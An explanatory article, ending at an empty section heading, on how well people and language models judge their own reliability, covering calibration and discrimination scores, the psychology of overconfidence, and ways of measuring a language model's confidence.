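# How well people and language models judge their own reliability

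## What self-assessment is and how it is scored

Metacognition is judging and steering one's own thinking. Its most measurable form is self-assessment, in which a person or a computer program gives an answer and then states a level of confidence in it. For example, a quiz contestant asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" and adds that she is 90% sure. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives the same answer with the same confidence. Both answers are correct, but one correct answer is only weak evidence that 90% was the right level of confidence, because a correct answer would be about as likely if the right level were 80%.

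The case raises three questions about stated confidence. Is it right on average, so that about nine in ten of all answers given at 90% are correct? Does it help identify errors by being lower on wrong answers than on correct ones? And does it come from self-knowledge, or only from features of the question that any onlooker could see?

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination (which psychologists also call "metacognitive sensitivity") is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have workable scores for both, but self-knowledge is harder to measure. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes human introspection as resting on privileged access, meaning information about oneself that is unavailable to an observer who sees only the question and one's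 past behaviour. A contestant who remembers learning the word "Canberra" at school has such information, but another contestant's 90% confidence may be just as accurate without it, based only on her belief that questions about capitals tend to be easy.

### Where a language model's answer and confidence come from

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. In the first and longest phase of training, developers adjust the numbers so that the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text.

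After that phase, the model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question by writing five more questions. In post-training, developers make it a better assistant by training it further on worked examples of good replies, on people's ratings of its replies, or on rewards that a program computes, for instance when a mathematical answer is correct. Many models also write out intermediate steps on the way to an answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

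A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Steyvers and Peters distinguish confidence that a model states in words when asked from confidence that researchers infer from its output. If a model answers "Canberra" and says it is "90% sure", the 90% is stated confidence, which the model generates token by token like any other text. The probability it assigned to the token "Canberra" is a separate number, which might be 0.97 or 0.6. A researcher can also ask the same question twenty times and count how often the same answer comes back. Next-token prediction doesn't force these numbers to agree, but they can all be scored the same way, because scoring requires only a confidence value for each answer and whether the answer was right.

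### Calibration

The crudest score is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The average stated confidence was 88% and the accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points.

An average can hide a lot, because too much confidence in one place cancels too little in another. The usual remedy in computer science is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

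ECE = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ |fⱼ − aⱼ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nⱼ the number in bin j, fⱼ their average confidence and aⱼ the share of them that are correct. ECE can be above zero even when average overconfidence is close to zero, as happened on one of the question sets that Michael and colleagues used. The model predicts the age at which a person will die and states the probability that its guess is within a given number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 54.1% confidence and the true average was 54.2%, so its overconfidence was almost zero. Its ECE was still 0.029, which means that its confidence within the bins was off by about 3 points on average, too high in some and too low in others.

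A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its ECE is near zero, but its confidence can't be used to identify the tenth of its answers that should be thrown away.

### Discrimination

The common score for discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph. Pick a confidence threshold, find the share of correct answers that lie at or above it and the share of wrong answers that do, plot one share against the other, and repeat for every threshold. The area under the resulting curve has a much plainer meaning. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the correct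 one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ P(the two are equal)

A value of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong, and 1 means that it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions.

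Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their level. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. This respondent's discrimination is perfect, but a user who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled each time.

### Two systems with the same Brier score

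Some scores take in both properties at once. The best known is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on verifying weather forecasts. For each answer, take the stated confidence f and the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and square the difference. The score is the average:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected score for stating a probability f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and they can also be used as a training signal.

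Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, 40 of which are right, and 70% to the other 50, 30 of which are right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 10 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.62 |
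| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |

System B's ECE is 0.10 because its answers at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time and its answers at 70% are right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.10 in each half. To calculate its AUROC, we pair each of its 70 correct answers with each of its 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, and the two tie in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (800 + 500)/2,100, or about 0.62. System A gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

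The Brier scores are equal, and it takes a little algebra to see why. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out a decomposition that Allan Murphy devised for forecasts:

Brier = O + C − R

O = a(1 − a)

C = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ (fⱼ − aⱼ)²

R = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ (aⱼ − a)²

Here a is overall accuracy, and each group j contains the answers given with the same confidence value. O depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right. C, the calibration term, uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, and a larger C makes the score worse. R, the resolution, measures how far accuracy in each group differs from overall accuracy. A larger R improves the score, because users can tell good answers from bad only if the groups differ in accuracy.

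Both systems have O = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. System A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21. System B's calibration error adds 0.01, because both its gaps are 0.10 and 0.10 squared is 0.01. Its resolution subtracts 0.01, because its two groups, at 80% and 60%, each lie 0.10 from the overall 70%. Its score is therefore also 0.21.

The two systems have the same total score, but System B is more useful in practice. If its overconfidence persists on new questions of the same kind, a user can read every "90%" as 80% and every "70%" as 60%. This correction reduces the calibration term to zero and the Brier score to 0.20, and leaves the AUROC unchanged. System A cannot be improved this way because it gives every answer the same confidence.

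### Why discrimination depends on skill

System A and System B have the same accuracy, so it is fair to compare their AUROCs. Real systems seldom match in this way. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who performs a two-choice task purely by chance. Half the answers are right, all of them by luck, so the person's confidence cannot discriminate between right and wrong answers. As skill rises, the person has more to base their confidence on, and the AUROC tends to rise even if they have become no better at self-assessment.

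To take skill out, psychologists turn to signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise. Say the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence on a scale from "clearly negative" to "clearly positive". Positive sentences give a bell curve of evidence values and negative ones give another, and the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the respondent's skill, which the theory writes as d′ ("d-prime"). One can estimate it from behaviour:

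d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the respondent calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that the respondent calls positive. d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

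The theory also sets an upper limit on how good confidence can be. An ideal respondent uses all the evidence and is more confident the further it lies from the dividing line. For an unbiased respondent with a d′ of 1, who is right 69% of the time, ideal confidence yields an AUROC of about 0.66. For one with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time, it yields about 0.80. Comparing raw AUROCs would therefore rank the second respondent far above the first, even though both use all their evidence.

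Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′, the d′ at which an ideal respondent's confidence ratings would separate right from wrong answers as well as the actual respondent's ratings did. Dividing meta-d′ by the respondent's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence draws on all the evidence that went into the answer. At 0.7, according to Fleming and Lau, 30% of that evidence is lost before the confidence rating. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, interpret values above 1 as a sign that confidence draws on something beyond what drove the answer, which can happen when a respondent picks up more information after deciding.

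*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of metacognition in people, using data from existing experiments. Across three datasets, AUROC was higher on the easiest items than on the hardest by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. The M-ratio differed by about 0.2 in the opposite direction, so it slightly overcorrects for difficulty.

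Servajean and Servajean found the same problem in language models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Their M-ratios ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.90, which is decent but below ideal in every case. AUROC closely tracked d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral's model had a lower AUROC on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek's had on the positive-or-negative task, but a higher M-ratio. Using AUROC alone would have made DeepSeek's model seem better at self-assessment because its task was easier.

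The M-ratio, too, reflects more than self-assessment. In the simulations and experiments described in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, it shifted with how cautiously people responded, meaning how much evidence they waited for before answering.

### What the scores leave out

ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. If 40 of System B's 50 answers at 70% were right instead of 30, it would be underconfident by 10 points on that half of its answers and overconfident by 10 on the other half. Its ECE would be 0.10 with a separate bin for each half, but zero with a single bin, because its average confidence and average accuracy would both be 80%. The placement of the bin edges also matters, because stated confidence clusters on round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that their non-reasoning models stated a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91% of answers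 to the life-expectancy questions. If bins are ten points wide, an answer at 90% falls on an edge and is grouped with answers at either 85% or 95%, depending on which bin includes that edge. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, which is sensible, but different bins could give a different ECE for the same answers.

Narrower bins contain fewer answers, so their measured accuracy is noisier. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten answers at 70% confidence, exactly seven will be correct only about a quarter of the time, and the gap between confidence and accuracy will average 11 percentage points from chance alone. With 100 answers, the average gap is still nearly 4 points. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and a small test makes a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated.

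Discrimination scores are also less reliable when they come from few trials. When Rahnev computed the 17 measures separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with samples of 50 trials and 0.86 with samples of 100. Scores taken on different days agreed less. The M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was 0.42 even with 400 trials, so M-ratio scores are a poor basis for calling one person better at self-assessment than another.

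Measured overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. On the life-expectancy task, Michael and colleagues could vary the difficulty while keeping everything else fixed. When the guess had to fall within one year of the truth, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, against a real probability of 9.6%. When it had to fall within twenty years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, against 92.0%. The models were thus overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The average overconfidence of 9 points therefore describes the models on that particular mix of questions. The mix also depended on which responses were usable, because the researchers kept only questions on which every model gave a usable response. This left 86 of 230 logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam.

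Discrimination scores also depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. On a quiz that mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones, anyone who can tell the two apart will get a high AUROC, even a bystander who rates the contestant's chances without hearing her answers. Fleming and Lau assume roughly constant difficulty for this sort of reason. They also point out that every measure of discrimination can be computed from one table that cross-tabulates confidence with correctness. That table doesn't record where the confidence came from, so testing for privileged access requires a different type of experiment, in which a second person or model tries to predict the same successes and failures from the outside.

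All of these measures require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which is easy for a two-choice task but often not for open-ended answers. Open-ended answers also cause a problem for the M-ratio, which needs a choice between two alternatives to compute d′. Cacioli argues that treating free-form trivia answers as two-choice responses puts the ratio near 1 by construction. He instead measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness, in the information-theoretic sense, is removed by knowing the confidence. On that measure, System A scores zero and System B about 4%. The four small open models he tested scored between 15% and 30% on one standard trivia set.

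His study, a single-author preprint, also shows how scoring errors can distort results. Its first two versions used an automatic scorer that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often missed a correct name when the model put it in a longer sentence. A check against human judges found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Under that scoring, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence appeared, in perfect rank order. With better scoring, one model's accuracy rose by 13 points, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. In a human check of further responses from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the repaired scorer rejected were still correct.

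## How people judge their own confidence, and how accurate they are

An early theory held that people judge how sure to be by inspecting their own memories. In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart proposed that an internal monitor detects whether an answer is in memory, even before the person can produce it. If he was right, a contestant who is 90% sure of "Canberra" is reporting the strength of a memory, and her confidence rests on direct, privileged access to it.

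Most researchers now think that people infer their confidence from indirect cues. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) reviews the evidence for this view and proposes a theory.

### Cues from the experience of answering

People are more confident in answers that come to them quickly, which generally helps them judge their accuracy because quick answers are more often right. Confidence also rises with fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. In several experiments, changes that only made an answer easier to reach also raised confidence in it. People are also more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, whether or not it is true.

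These experiences can outweigh the reasons themselves. In a 2008 experiment by Koriat and others, people who listed four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who listed one. They had given more support for their answer, but a fourth reason is hard to find, and they apparently took the effort as a sign that their case was weak. People also fail to take into account things they know, such as that memories fade. In a 2004 experiment, people studied pairs of words and predicted how well they would remember them. The predictions were about the same whether they expected the test immediately, in a week or in a year.

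People's confidence does depend on the evidence, but they may weigh it badly. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people focus on how strongly the evidence points one way and neglect how much of it there is. On their account, people will be more confident that most diners like a restaurant when four out of five recommend it than when sixty out of a hundred do, although the larger group is better evidence.

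### Agreement among the considerations that come to mind

Koriat's theory ties several of these cues together. He proposes that a person choosing between two answers draws a small sample of considerations from memory, such as facts, associations, images or hunches. Each consideration favours one answer and counts equally, and the person picks the answer that most of them favour. Confidence depends on how well the considerations agree. Confident answers also tend to be faster, because agreement ends the search early. In one version of the model, a person stops once three considerations in a row favour the same answer.

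Suppose people who never learned the capital of Australia have to choose between Sydney and Canberra. Sydney is large and famous and has the opera house, so say that 70% of the considerations that could come to mind favour it. If each person draws seven considerations and chooses the city that most of them favour, the binomial distribution implies that 87% of people will choose Sydney. On average, about 5.2 of their seven considerations will support their choice, compared with about 4.3 for people who choose Canberra. Each person has a 33% chance of drawing six or seven considerations for Sydney, but only a 0.4% chance of drawing that many for Canberra. The model therefore implies that people who give the popular answer will be more confident, even when that answer is wrong.

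Koriat came to this idea through a puzzling result in a 1975 study. He had people match pairs of opposites from languages they had never heard, such as *tuun* and *luk*, with their English equivalents, *deep* and *shallow*. They did better than chance, perhaps because of how the words sound. More surprisingly, they seemed to know which guesses were good. The matches they called totally wild guesses were right 53.6% of the time, and those they gave the highest confidence rating were right 65.9% of the time. A year later he gave 100 people 85 such pairs and deliberately included many that most people match wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident in the wrong match than in the right one.

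Koriat found the same with general knowledge. In a 2008 study, 41 people answered 105 two-option questions, again including many deceptive ones. Confidence averaged 70.9% when people chose the majority's answer and 64.6% when they chose the other, and the difference reached about 20 points on the questions with the most agreement. The difference remained after Koriat adjusted for some people being more confident than others overall. He measured the relationship between confidence and correctness with gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Gamma averaged +0.47 on questions where most people chose the right answer and −0.24 on questions where most chose the wrong one. *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) reviews evidence from several other domains that people are more confident when they choose the popular answer.

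Confident people can be right without having detected that they are right. The popular answer to most questions is correct, so if people are more confident in popular answers, they will also tend to be more confident in correct ones.

People also tend to be more confident in answers they give consistently. Three students did the word-matching task twenty times each, on successive days where possible. All three were more confident about the pairs they matched more consistently, with correlations of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.79. Three people is a tiny sample, but the 2008 study found a similar pattern. When its participants answered the questions a second time, they repeated 95% of the answers they had first given with above-median confidence and 74% of those they had given with below-median confidence. Steyvers and Peters point out that researchers do something similar with language models when they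 ask the same question repeatedly and use agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence.

The theory has some weaknesses. Koriat settled on a sample of about seven because people who listed their reasons produced 3.17 on average, and he assumed that many more are never put into words. He also grants that one could adapt older models to make the same predictions. And agreement can't fully explain confidence, since the amount of information a question brings to mind also raises it, whichever answer the information favours.

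Still, the theory plausibly explains overconfidence. Considerations can all favor the same wrong answer, so agreement among them is usually higher than accuracy. Koriat checked this on 36 of his general-knowledge questions. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 12.4 points, but it exceeded the share of other people who gave the same answer by only 6.8. It was 12.8 points below the rate at which people repeated their own answers, though that rate may be high partly because they remembered their first answers.

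### The classic calibration studies

Those 36 questions came from a set that Koriat had chosen to include many deceptive items, so they don't show how overconfident people usually are. Psychologists had been measuring that long before his theory, mostly with one experimental design. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, illustrate it with the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The participant picks an answer and states the probability that it is right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that typically about 60% of answers given with 70% confidence are right, as are about 75% of those given with 90% confidence.

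In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied whether people who know more are also better at judging how much they know. Some of their tasks were almost impossible. In one, people judged whether each of twelve children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 68%. In another, people read market reports on twelve stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, and their average confidence was 65%. Anyone who realised how little the drawings and reports helped would have said 50% nearly every time.

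In the same year, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein studied answers that people said they were certain of. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people who were 100% sure were right only 70 to 85% of the time. Because people might have misunderstood probabilities and used "100%" loosely, the researchers asked for odds in a second experiment. Participants saw over a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, picked the more common cause in each pair, and gave the odds that they were right. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 should be wrong about once in a hundred such answers, but the participants were wrong far more often than their odds implied. Koriat and colleagues report that people were confident enough in these answers to risk money on them.

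### Who does well, and what practice can teach

Weather forecasters do much better. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that forecasters who attach probabilities to their predictions are quite well calibrated, and suggested that years of daily practice explain it. Forecasting is unusually easy to learn from because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows by the end of the next day whether it rained, has little room to dispute the result, and makes another forecast straight away. In 1987, Gideon Keren reported good calibration among expert bridge players, who find out within minutes whether they made the contract they expected to make.

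Feedback may not be the cause, because forecasters also differ from the usual student volunteers in their training and in the quantities they predict. Lichtenstein and colleagues presented the effect of experience as an assumption. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports a direct test, in which ordinary people were trained. The participants improved, and a shorter version with three sessions produced the same pattern of learning. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

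Other remedies did worse. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) found that few worked at all, and suspected that those few worked by giving people hints about how to change their answers. Such hints can correct calibration without changing discrimination, as the correction to System B's confidence did.

### The hard-easy effect and regression to the mean

The drawings and the stock reports were very hard tasks. On easy tests Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the opposite error, underconfidence. The simplest explanation of this hard-easy effect is that difficulty changes confidence less than it changes accuracy. Suppose a person's confidence moves only half as far as her accuracy, around a midpoint of 75%:

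confidence = 75% + ½ × (accuracy − 75%)

| Test | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 62.5% | +12.5 points |
| Medium | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Easy | 95% | 85% | −10 points |

She follows the same rule on all three tests, so we don't need to assume that hard questions make her boastful and easy ones make her modest.

People's confidence may change too little with the difficulty of a question because they can't see that difficulty directly. They get only a rough impression of it, so it is sensible to keep their confidence fairly close to their usual success rate. This is a case of regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Michael and colleagues call this the most parsimonious explanation of the hard-easy effect.

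Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can make the same judgments look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the researcher sorts them. Suppose the researcher groups all the answers that a person gave with 95% confidence. Some had only an 85% chance of being right, but random error raised the person's stated confidence to 95%. Few had more than a 95% chance, since there is so little room above it. Fewer than 95% of the answers will therefore be right, which looks like overconfidence. If the researcher instead groups all the questions on which the true chance of success was 95%, stated confidence has more room to err downward than upward, so its average will be below 95%, which looks like underconfidence.

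Luck in the test scores adds to the effect. If a researcher calls a set of questions hard because people scored badly on it, some of those low scores reflect bad luck, which wouldn't be expected to lower people's confidence. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the questions by one group's scores and measuring overconfidence in another group.

Regression explains why overconfidence shrinks as questions get easier, but not how overconfident people are overall. If the midpoint in the formula were 85% instead of 75%, the same person would be overconfident on every test where she scored below 85%, and the regression argument doesn't show which midpoint is right. Koriat's model helps explain overconfidence on the hardest questions. When only 10% of people get a question right, the other 90% agree on the wrong answer, so the model predicts high confidence. In his data, the questions that most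 people got right and those that most got wrong differed far more in accuracy than in confidence.

### Whether the test questions are to blame

A test full of such questions would make almost anyone look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned of this in 1976, giving the example of a question about whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. In the early 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin turned the warning into a general objection to the research on overconfidence. They argued that people learn from experience which cues work and how well. Suppose someone has learned that when only one of two German cities has a team in the top football league, that city is the larger one 80% of the time. If she relies on this cue and says she is 80% sure, she will be perfectly calibrated on pairs of cities drawn at random. But quiz writers like surprising questions, and if the cue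 fails on half of the pairs they choose, she will be right only 50% of the time at 80% confidence, even though her knowledge of the cue is accurate.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, distinguishes the probability of a single case from a relative frequency. He argues that researchers who ignore this distinction treat many judgments as errors even though they violate no rule of probability theory. Koriat notes that when people judge a frequency, by estimating how many of a whole series of answers they got right, their overconfidence disappears and sometimes turns into underconfidence.

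Several studies that drew their questions at random found less overconfidence or none, which supports the objection. But others drew questions at random and still found it, including one by Griffin and Tversky in 1992 and one by Lyle Brenner and colleagues in 1996. The evidence for the hard-easy effect is similarly mixed. The choice of questions probably produced part of the overconfidence in the classic studies, and the size of that part varies from test to test. A figure such as "75% right at 90% confidence" is therefore a poor estimate of how overconfident people are in everyday life.

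Koriat agrees that random samples are better for that purpose, but he defends using deceptive questions to find out whether confidence is tied to an answer's popularity or to its correctness. Researchers can't tell from ordinary questions, because the popular answer is usually also the right one.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy pointed out in 2008 that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to other people's. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate.

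Overprecision is clearest when people give ranges. A researcher asks participants for a range that they are 98% sure contains the population of Brazil, then does the same for many other quantities. If the participants' confidence were accurate, about 2% of the true values would fall outside their ranges. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20 to 50% did, and called the bias nearly universal. Trick questions are a less convincing explanation here, because a participant who is unsure can always give a wider range.

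In a 1977 survey by Patricia Cross, a familiar example of overplacement, 94% of college professors rated their own work as above average. On a given test, people who overplace themselves often underestimate their own scores, and people who underplace themselves often overestimate them. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. Suppose someone expects a typical quiz score to be 6 out of 10. Her estimate of her own score moves half of the way from 6 towards the truth, and her estimate of other people's scores moves a quarter of the way. If everyone gets 2 on a hard quiz, she thinks she got 4 and the others got 5, so she overestimates her score but places herself below average. If everyone gets 10 on an easy quiz, she thinks she got 8 and the others got 7, so she underestimates her score but places herself above average.

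Researchers can't distinguish overestimation from overprecision using people's confidence in single answers, because "I'm 90% sure that I'm right" is both an estimate of how well someone did on the question and a claim about how precise their knowledge is.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about overconfidence is that the least competent people are the most overconfident. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with their peers. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, meaning that about 12% of people did worse, but they placed themselves at the 62nd. Top scorers placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning concluded that people who lack a skill both make mistakes and fail to notice them, because recognising a right answer takes the same skills as giving one.

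In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected that regression to the mean, together with a general tendency to rate oneself above average, would produce the same pattern. Suppose that the average person guesses the 65th percentile and that guesses rise by only a fifth of a point for each point of actual rank. The bottom quarter has an average rank of 12.5 and will guess 57.5 on average, while the top quarter has an average rank of 87.5 and will guess 72.5. The worst performers then overestimate their rank by 45 points and the best underestimate theirs by 15, although everyone follows the same rule and nobody is especially lacking in self-insight. Luck exaggerates the gap, since some people are in the bottom quarter only because they had a bad day, and their guesses may reflect their usual ability. Researchers can remove the effect of luck by using one half of a test to sort people into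 quarters and the other half to score them.

The criticism doesn't change the basic observation that people who do badly greatly overrate themselves on average. An employer who relies on self-ratings will be misled whatever the explanation. But the pattern can't establish by itself that low performers are worse at judging themselves than high performers.

Other evidence gives the double burden some support. In their last study, Kruger and Dunning briefly trained some students in logic. The low scorers among them then lowered their estimates of how they had done on a test they had already taken. Regression alone doesn't predict that change, because the test scores stayed the same. Less skilled people may also be worse at discrimination simply because they have less evidence to base their confidence on, as respondents with a low d′ do.

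However, more skill doesn't seem to make people better at recognising their own mistakes. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Yuhan Han and David Dunning, 2024) compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, this was because they got more answers right and were suitably confident about those. On the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts. Their resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was about as low as the nonexperts'. Someone who takes an expert's advice can thus expect fewer errors, but the expert's confidence is no better a guide to which answers are wrong.

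## What a language model's stated confidence is based on

People seem to infer how sure they are from cues such as how fast an answer came to them. Researchers can study the basis of a language model's confidence more directly, by running the model again, reading the probabilities it computes and, if the developer has published the model, inspecting and changing its internal calculations. This gives them five main ways to get a confidence figure, and the figures often differ.

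Suppose a small model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Source of the figure | What the researcher does | Confidence in "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads off the probability of the text "Canberra" | 45% |
| Self-evaluation | Shows the model its answer and reads off the probability of "True" | 80% |
| Answer agreement | Asks 20 times and counts the answers that mean Canberra | 70% |
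| Probe | Trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity | 60% |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | 95% |

### The probability of the answer's text

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If the model splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra" and gives them probabilities of 0.46 and 0.98, the answer's probability is about 0.45.

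The probability a language model gives an answer is the chance that it writes exactly that text, which can differ a lot from the chance that the answer is right. Say a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives 45% to "Canberra", 25% to "The capital is Canberra", 20% to "Sydney" and 10% to "Melbourne". It puts 70% on the right city, but only 45% on "Canberra" alone. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a real example, a question about which type of lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle. One likelihood score was 0.82 for "Concave" but only 0.59 for "Concave lens", which means the same thing, and also 0.59 for the wrong answer, "Convex".

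Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because each option has a one-token label, such as "B". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

On open-ended trivia, token probabilities can still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for the model's stated confidence.

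This method works much less well on mathematics. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found an ECE of at least 0.68 for the token probabilities of three small models on mathematics problems. One likely reason is that the models wrote out their work before answering. Once a model has written a calculation that ends in 42, it gives "42" a high probability as the answer, even if the calculation is wrong. Outsiders also can't use this method on many commercial models, because their token probabilities aren't public.

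### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem of wording. They had the model answer a question, showed it the question with its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability the model gave to "True", which they called P(True). In the example, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" should get similar values, because the model is judging a claim instead of choosing how to phrase it. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans studied a similar measure for questions with several correct answers.

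Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and programming. It separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. But calibration was poor unless the prompt included worked examples of the task. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration and did little for discrimination. Models also tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. They judged an answer better after seeing several others they had given to the same question, perhaps because seeing "Sydney" as an alternative makes a model less certain of "Canberra".

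They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The correct value is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right, which is 70% in the example. A model trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which arithmetic and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, so it depended on the information in the prompt as well as on what the model learned in training. It may also have reflected how hard a question is for anyone, which would not require self-knowledge.

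### Agreement among repeated answers

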